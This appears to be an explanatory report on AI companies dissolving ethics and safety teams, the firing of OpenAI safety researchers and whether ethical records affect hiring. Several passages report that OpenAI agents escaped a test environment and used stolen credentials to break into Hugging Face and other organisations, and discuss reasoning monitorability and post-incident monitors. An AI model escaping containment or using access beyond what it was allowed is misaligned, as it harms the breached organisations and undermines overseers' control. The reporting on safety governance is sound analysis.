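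OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. According to Lawfare, the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Office politics may also have contributed. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so his team had probably lost much of its protection before he resigned.

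More safety researchers then left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He thought people were giving up individually rather than agreeing to leave together. Senior staff outside safety were leaving too, but losing nearly half the safety group within months is far more than normal turnover.

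These resignations also led journalists to discover that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Five senators sent OpenAI questions in July, and two more members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, followed in August.

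The next two closures caused less trouble. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, partly so that he could publish more freely. The team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought neither was ready. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was distributing his staff among other teams. In February 2026 the company did the same with Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven that explained its mission to employees and the public. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July.

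### Safety joins research

OpenAI changed its safety organisation twice in July 2026. Early in the month, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

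After a merger like this, safety researchers work alongside the model's builders and should hear about problems early. Product teams consulted many of the ethics staff in the interview studies too late. But an executive responsible for both research and safety also has to settle conflicts between them. The chief executive is more likely to hear both sides when safety has its own leader, equal in rank to the head of research.

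That month OpenAI also disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task. The disclosure made any change to OpenAI's safety staff much more newsworthy.

On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. The previous December, OpenAI had advertised for someone to lead this work at a salary of $555,000.

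OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that OpenAI and the *Financial Times* described this arrangement in largely the same way and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. They disagreed about whether it still amounted to a team.

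Who combines the separate assessments matters more than the name. A model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, yet be dangerous because it can do both. The change may be minor if Jain's staff still assess the whole model before launch. But if each specialist signs off only on their own subject, OpenAI has lost an important check, even if everyone kept their job.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and previously Meta's chief ethicist, left in August. Her departure was the most directly connected to AI ethics of any at OpenAI in this period.

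### Three firings in October

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, without giving details.

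The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes three quite different situations.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that the company was working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way.

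Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or software check it for signs that the model may misbehave. Some new designs would make that reasoning harder to read. Balesni says senior leaders knew he was discussing the proposed agreement with outsiders, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

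Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied punishing the researchers for their views. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but followed a "breach of trust". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) later gave a possible reason for the company's suspicion. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. People use disappearing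 messages to hide misconduct, but many security-conscious people use them routinely.

The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had enforced loosely until then. They nearly say this themselves when they write that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the policy said at the time, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting technical secrets, and *Bloomberg* reported that some of the information concerned the design of its infrastructure. But because OpenAI has withheld the details, outsiders can't check its account.

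In an earlier case, OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028 as confidential, and denied that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. Both cases were partly about how much safety staff may tell outside experts, whose help they often need.

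The law probably does not protect the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He added that this did not make the firings right (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

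### David Robinson resigns

Two days after news of the firings, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. Before that he had worked in AI ethics, co-founding Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". Failures were tolerable when chatbots could do little, but they become more serious as models grow more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) adds that Robinson considered his former colleagues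 smart, hard-working and well-intentioned. He objected to how the company worked, so replacing a few executives would not resolve his complaint.

OpenAI responded that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Neither the company nor Robinson is known to have linked his resignation to the firings. Some readers were cynical, including one quoted in a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), who wanted everybody who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own. A wealthy critic can still be right, but money does make it easier to resign, and poorer colleagues with the same worries may stay and keep quiet.

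### Who thought less of these companies?

OpenAI's 2024 closures measurably hurt its standing among researchers, some of whom resigned. The evidence from 2026 is mostly statements. Matias (2026), a scholar of technology and society, called Robinson's resignation "huge news" and wrote that people needed to take action when someone so pragmatic gave up on change from inside. Matias evidently knows and admires Robinson, so this is not an independent judgement. Achiam's response to the firings was more surprising, since he had held a senior post at OpenAI until July. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he said OpenAI had disclosed too little to justify such a damaging step.

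The fired researchers also say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are right, the amount of public protest will understate the damage. The researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which shows wide concern about the speed of AI development. But the statement came out before the firings, so the signatures were not a reaction to them.

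FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor, but no research conference is known to have done the same to Twitter, Microsoft or Meta. Researchers had less to protest about at these companies, because none of them had ordered a well-known scientist to withdraw a paper.

Surveys of corporate reputation cover the whole company, so they are little help in judging the effect of cutting a safety team. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is a closer measure of specialists' opinion. Its expert panel gave OpenAI a D+ in December 2024 and a C in July 2025, when OpenAI ranked second to Anthropic. The institute praised OpenAI for being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The panel and the criteria changed between the two editions, so the higher grade does not prove that OpenAI's reputation recovered, but it suggests that experts will give a company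 credit for new commitments after it has closed a safety team.

Customers and investors did not visibly react to the 2024 closures. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users by August 2024, twice as many as the previous November. In October, the month OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, investors valued the company at $157 billion. The resignations may have slowed OpenAI's growth slightly, but a small effect would be hard to detect when the company was growing so fast.

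Governments paid more attention in 2026. As soon as news broke that OpenAI had fired three researchers, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused the company of firing whistleblowers, and campaigners joined in (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, 2026). On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

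This scrutiny had begun before the firings. Rep. Greg Casar had led 28 members of Congress in demanding information about the Hugging Face break-in, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). In August, The Next Web counted several letters from politicians to AI companies but no hearings, subpoenas or new rules.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries concerned the safety of AI models and the break-ins. In the same week, OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, so nobody can tell how much the firings alone hurt its standing with officials.

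Criticism has occasionally made a company back down. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements in 2024, and Altman repeated the 20% promise that August, this time for safety work across the whole company. But none of the four companies is known to have reopened a team it closed.

### Expendable, or closer to products?

Closing an ethics or safety team may mean that executives thought they could do without the work, or that they wanted its members to sit with product teams. Both can be partly true. Suppose a company has a 20-person team that makes 100 recommendations a year, of which product teams accept 20. The company disperses the team among its product teams. Five people leave, and the other 15 spend 40% of their time on their old work, the equivalent of six full-time staff, or 30% of the original effort. They now make 30 recommendations a year, but their new colleagues trust them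 and accept 60%, or 18.

The company has cut the work by 70% but lost only two accepted recommendations. It has probably also lost the research papers, along with any advice that a product should not exist, since people rarely recommend abolishing their own team's product. An outsider who counted staff, or only changes to products, would miss this.

Distinguishing the two explanations would require figures from before and after a team closed, such as the hours and computing power spent on ethics and safety work, how long before launch that work began, and how often staff delayed or stopped a release. No company has published a full set of these figures.

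Twitter is the clearest case of a company treating the work as expendable, because it dismissed the people and did not say that anyone would take over. Microsoft is the best evidence that a company moved the work to other teams. Its full-time responsible AI staff outnumbered the seven people it dismissed by about 18 to one, and by 2024 more than 400 people in total worked on responsible AI. But Microsoft gave no comparable figure for the period before it broke up the larger team, and it is impossible to tell from staff numbers whether anyone still helped designers apply the rules. Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the change, which also counts against the idea that Microsoft moved people mainly to make ethics work more effective.

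OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised is strong evidence that the team had low priority even before it closed. The shrinking time for testing also suggests that safety work had low priority by then. Testers reportedly had about six months with GPT-4, but only nine days with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Superalignment's closure cannot have caused the rush, because the team still existed during those nine days and its job was long-term research rather than launch testing.

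The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Casar and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the warnings came before the July merger, OpenAI's earlier, more separate safety organisation could not slow the tests either.

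Since then OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the lawmakers. It has also built new monitors, and says they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events. These steps are good evidence that safety work continued under the new structure. The replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because their designers already knew about this one, and a monitor that raises constant false alarms could also have passed. The threat of regulation may have contributed more to the pause than the merger did.

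The date a team closed is a poor guide to when the company lost interest in its work. Microsoft had cut its team from about 30 people to seven before closing it, Meta's Responsible AI team had already shrunk, and the Superalignment team had been short of computing power. Journalists tend to report the final closure or a famous resignation, and seldom notice when a team keeps its name but loses staff and budget. Comparing the months just before and after a closure would understate the change, because much of the loss had already happened.

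## Does a company's ethical record affect hiring?

OpenAI lost some of its safety researchers when it closed their teams, but technology companies employ far more AI scientists who work on other things. Companies that compete hardest for those scientists are somewhat more likely to publish ethical principles. In field experiments with online and data-entry workers, employers that described themselves as socially responsible attracted more applicants or workers who asked for less pay. There is less evidence that a poor ethical record keeps AI scientists away, and in 2025 Meta hired some of the most sought-after ones by offering them very large sums.

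### Asking for more than money

Companies have reason to consider the views of AI scientists because they are hard to replace. A doctorate takes five or six years, and universities can't train many more people at short notice. In 2015 Uber hired 50 AI scientists away from Carnegie Mellon University, and by 2018 specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. When every serious employer pays that much, a company may have to offer something else as well. Ahmed and Jia argue that it can offer a commitment to responsible AI.

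Scientists often want the respect of other scientists and the freedom to choose their research. The head of Skymind, an AI company, said employers would have little success promising researchers "lots of money and zero peer recognition". According to Ahmed and Jia, AI scientists are also among the strongest supporters of responsible AI, partly because they notice faults early and partly because most research on those faults comes from the universities that trained them. Companies can please them at little expense by publishing a set of principles.

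Losing valued staff doesn't always change what a company does. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, kept working for the US immigration enforcement agency even though, according to its chief executive, some of his favourite employees had left because of that work.

### Principles and job advertisements

No complete list of companies with published principles existed, so Ahmed and Jia built one to test their argument. They started with 8,734 companies that held a US patent on AI or had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each company's principles and used a web archive to find out when they first appeared. They found principles in English at only 125 companies, or 1.4%. The texts were similar, and most covered privacy, transparency, fairness and bias.

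The researchers measured each company's demand for AI scientists by counting its American advertisements, over the previous three years, for AI jobs that required a PhD. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with several factors at once, to relate this demand to whether the company had published principles. They allowed for industry, size, revenue, research spending and patents. Only 496 companies had all of these figures, which came from a database of companies listed on stock exchanges. The main results therefore leave out private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

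| One unit more of | Change in the odds of having principles | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI scientists | +22% | 0.004 |
| Demand for deep learning scientists | +22% | 0.016 |
| Demand for other AI scientists | +6% | 0.576 |
| AI research papers | +30% | 0.001 |
| AI patents | About zero | 0.700 |
| Papers written with universities | +28% | Below 0.001 |
| Recruits from universities that do more responsible AI research | +19% | 0.083 |

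The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed, so a lower value is stronger evidence of a link.

As Ahmed and Jia expected, companies' AI papers predicted whether they published principles, but their patents didn't. They argue that the scientists who do AI research campaign for responsible AI, while the inventors who turn it into patents mostly don't. If companies published principles simply because they used a lot of AI, patents should have predicted them too.

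The comparison between kinds of scientist is less convincing. Deep learning, which trains programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells, now underlies nearly all leading AI, but at the time few people knew how to do it well. Ahmed and Jia predicted that demand for these especially scarce researchers would be more strongly linked with principles than demand for AI scientists in general. The two links were equally strong. The link for AI scientists outside deep learning was weaker, but with so few companies, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

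### How big is a 22% increase in odds?

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p/(1 − p).

If 20 companies in 100 have principles, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Raising the odds by 22% gives 0.305, which is a probability of 23.4%, so the probability rises by only 3.4 percentage points.

One unit of demand is also a lot more than one advertisement, because Ahmed and Jia measured demand in logarithms. With natural logarithms, adding one unit means multiplying the number of advertisements by about 2.7. Doubling them adds only 0.69 units. The regression coefficient for demand was 0.202, so a doubling multiplies the odds by

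e^(0.202 × 0.69) = 1.15.

Companies with twice as many advertisements therefore have about 15% higher odds of having principles. Among the 1,828 companies in the researchers' summary of their data, 4.65% had principles. For a typical company in that group, 15% higher odds would raise the probability to 5.3%, or about seven more companies in every 1,000. At most 85 of the 496 companies in the regression (17%) could have had principles, and even from 17%, the same increase in odds would raise the probability only to 19%.

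The 15% is approximate because the published figures don't quite fit the researchers' description of how they calculated demand. The highest value was 17.1. If that were the natural logarithm of a yearly count, one company would have posted about 27 million advertisements for AI scientists with PhDs in a year. Perhaps the researchers added the logarithms for three years instead of averaging them, which would give about 300 advertisements a year, a believable number. In that case, doubling the advertisements in all three years would be associated with about 52% higher odds, and the probability would rise from 4.65% to 6.9%, which is still a small change.

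### Other explanations

A company might both hire AI scientists and publish principles because it is in the public eye. Journalists and regulators pay attention to well-known AI companies, so those companies have more reason to publish principles even if no job candidate reads them. Allowing for size and revenue only partly accounts for this attention, since two companies of the same size can attract very different amounts of it.

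Ahmed and Jia also consider another explanation, that companies doing AI research may adopt principles because they know more about its dangers. To check, they included research papers and demand for deep learning scientists in the same regression. Demand still predicted whether a company had principles, but papers no longer did. This supports their own explanation, but the two effects are hard to separate because companies that publish many papers also tend to advertise for many scientists, and only a few dozen companies had principles.

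The link with universities fits either explanation. Scientists who work with academics may come to care more about responsible AI and press their employer for it, or they may simply tell the company about risks it had missed.

Publishing principles also doesn't show that a company acts on them. Google had published its principles more than two years before it dismissed Timnit Gebru. Companies' principles are similar, which suggests that any bargaining by scientists didn't win them much. If scientists had used their scarcity to press for major concessions, such as a right to publish or a veto over military contracts, the companies' promises would probably vary more.

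### Experiments on job seekers

Field experiments are better at showing whether an employer's conduct affects who wants to work for it, because the researcher randomly chooses who learns about that conduct. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments.

In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very short jobs for small payments. Some workers read about the company's gifts to charity and others didn't. All of them then named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute's work on an image. Burbano drew the actual payment at random, and anyone who had asked for more than that didn't get the job. Workers had good reason to be honest, because exaggerating couldn't raise their pay but could lose them work they wanted.

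The 434 workers asked for about 12% less pay on average if they had read about the charity, although the evidence was weak. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. They normally asked for about seven cents more than other workers, but gave up most of that premium after reading about the charity. If AI scientists behaved similarly, a good ethical record would help a company most in hiring the strongest candidates.

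In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Applicants who read that it aimed to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 that the others bid. But only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids inflated the gap, which fell to around $30 when Burbano removed the extreme bids. The message also promised excellent service to consumers, which may have had its own effect. The start-up had only stated an intention and gave no evidence of acting on it, so a company that is ethics washing could presumably get the same discount, at least until its staff found out.

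For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The researchers sent each of them one of four emails at random, offering either $11 or $15 an hour, with or without four sentences explaining that the company charged some charitable clients only what the work cost. Those sentences raised applications by about 24%, compared with 32% for the higher wage.

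The people who applied after reading them were also faster and more accurate, and Hedblom and colleagues estimated that each unit of their work cost about 25% less as a result. At that rate, a company with at least 411 such workers could profitably spend $1 million a year on social responsibility. But Hedblom and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, also involving List, in which social responsibility led some employees to behave worse.

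None of these people were AI scientists, and the good deeds were mostly gifts or discounts for charities, whereas an AI scientist deciding whether to join a company has to think about what its product does. The experiments also tested good news about an unfamiliar employer. A candidate for a job at Google already knows a lot about the company, and might react more strongly to bad news than these workers did to good news. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with AI scientists, although a recruiter could easily do so by adding a sentence about safety or fairness to a random half of their messages.

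Even if the 12% from Burbano's first experiment did apply to AI scientists, a competitor could overcome it. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at a company she considers responsible, and would accept 12% less to work there than at one she doesn't. A rival would have to offer more than

$1 million / 0.88 = $1.14 million.

A company's ethical record affects hiring when competing companies' pay offers are within a few per cent of one another, but not when one of them offers several times the going rate.

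### What AI researchers think of companies

A company's record can affect hiring only if researchers distinguish between companies, as they did in a 2019 survey. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents expressed moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries, according to the results published in 2021. Facebook had one of the world's leading AI laboratories at the time, so a poor reputation evidently didn't stop it from recruiting good scientists, though it may have had to pay them more.

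Later surveys have asked about companies in general. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States. EMARKETER reported that 55% of them had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that experts at universities were much more likely to lack confidence than those in industry.

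That difference could mean distrust affects hiring, with sceptical scientists staying at universities and trusting ones joining companies. But people may also come to trust companies after working for one, or defend their employer because they depend on it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by surveying doctoral students about companies before their first job and again a few years later.

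The largest of these surveys suggests that researchers' ethical concerns are too varied for a company to satisfy with one promise. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, more than three-quarters of them at universities or other research organisations. Asked for their biggest worry, 10.6% described malicious use of AI, 8.8% misinformation, 4.5% bias, 4% privacy and 4% the problem of controlling AI. Another 3.9% were most worried about a few organisations gaining too much power, a concern that a large company can hardly address by publishing principles.

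O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone can worry about misinformation but still think AI is good overall and feel comfortable working at almost any of the large developers. The researchers' concerns are therefore weak evidence that they would turn down a job offer.

### Who stayed and who moved

The best-known figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to one.

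Anthropic's high retention figure and Meta's low one are what we would expect if a reputation for safety helped to keep staff. Google DeepMind fits less well, because it kept far more of its staff than OpenAI did, although the AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI higher in July 2025. DeepMind had other ways of keeping them. *Business Insider* reported that spring that some of its British staff had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving.

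The ratios may also partly reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and all of them were equally likely to switch to the other company, three would join Anthropic for each one who left it, still well short of eight to one. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success mainly to the independence it gave researchers and its culture of open debate. Staff also had a financial reason to stay, since Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in spring 2023 to $61.5 billion in March 2025. But OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold in roughly the same period, so money alone probably doesn't explain why more of its people left.

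Meta then tried to overcome researchers' loyalty with large pay offers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Within weeks, at least eight OpenAI researchers had joined Meta. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted when Meta doubled the offer.

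Meta was still able to hire some of the field's most sought-after scientists less than two years after breaking up its Responsible AI team. Its ethical record may have raised the pay it had to offer, but so may the disappointing launch of its latest AI models that April, which made the company a less attractive place to do research. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much either one added. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the researchers he was recruiting cared about having a lot of computing power and few people to manage, so scientists in high demand can evidently ask for more than pay without asking for anything related to ethics.

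Anthropic lost few people to Meta. Benjamin Mann, one of its founders, said that colleagues turned down large offers because at Meta they could at best make money, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. A founder has an obvious interest in saying this, but the people who refused gave up a lot of money, which is better evidence of conviction than any survey answer. However, Anthropic already attracted people worried about AI, so the refusals do not show that most AI scientists would make the same choice.

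Several people who left AI companies in early 2026 gave ethical reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, left in March because she thought the company had agreed to supply the Pentagon without considering surveillance and autonomous weapons carefully enough. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

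We can't tell from these cases how common such reasons are, because people who resign on principle are more likely to publicize their reasons than people who leave for a higher salary. An independent, anonymous exit survey that included those who left quietly would be more informative.

### All candidates, or only ethics and safety staff?

Candidates for ethics and safety jobs have the most obvious reason to mind when a company dismisses people who do that work, and most of those who left Google and OpenAI in protest worked on ethics or safety. But Burbano's first experiment suggests the effect could be somewhat wider. Afterwards, 46% of the workers who had read about the company's charity agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer, and those who agreed had asked for less pay. They seem to have thought that a company generous to strangers would also treat them fairly. If candidates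 reason this way, a firing could put off people with no interest in AI ethics, because it suggests how the company treats employees who disagree with it. Moving a team's members to other jobs would probably alarm them less.

Ethics researchers have the least power to make a company change, of all the people its ethical record might deter. Their job market was poor in 2025. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) described ethicists "scrounging for work", and The Hustle's *There's no time for ethics in the AI arms race* contrasted their prospects with the "exorbitant pay packages" offered to some other AI specialists.

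Job advertisements that ask for expertise in AI ethics are not always for research jobs. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that employers were seeking more than 100,000 people a year with expertise in AI ethics and governance. But many of those jobs were in finance, where a bank might want a risk manager who understands AI rules rather than someone to research fairness.

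There are some signs that the leading AI developers want to hire people trained in ethics. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes philosophers helping to train AI models to be less eager to please. But these jobs involve shaping a product, and a company could fill a few of them without employing anyone to study whom its products harm.

Safety researchers are in a stronger position than ethics researchers because many are deep learning scientists, whom every large developer wants to hire. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. If Ahmed and Jia are right about bargaining power, companies should worry more about offending safety researchers, even when both groups object to the same decision.

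A company that puts off ethically minded candidates may not notice. Suppose 1,000 people apply for its research jobs each year, and 100 of them care a great deal about ethics. If half of those 100 stop applying after a controversial firing, the total falls by only 5%, which the company could easily attribute to a competitor's recruitment drive. But the share of applicants who care a great deal about ethics falls from 10% to 5.3%. If the company's hires reflect that share, it will still fill every post, but over the years fewer of its scientists will object when a product team ignores a warning.
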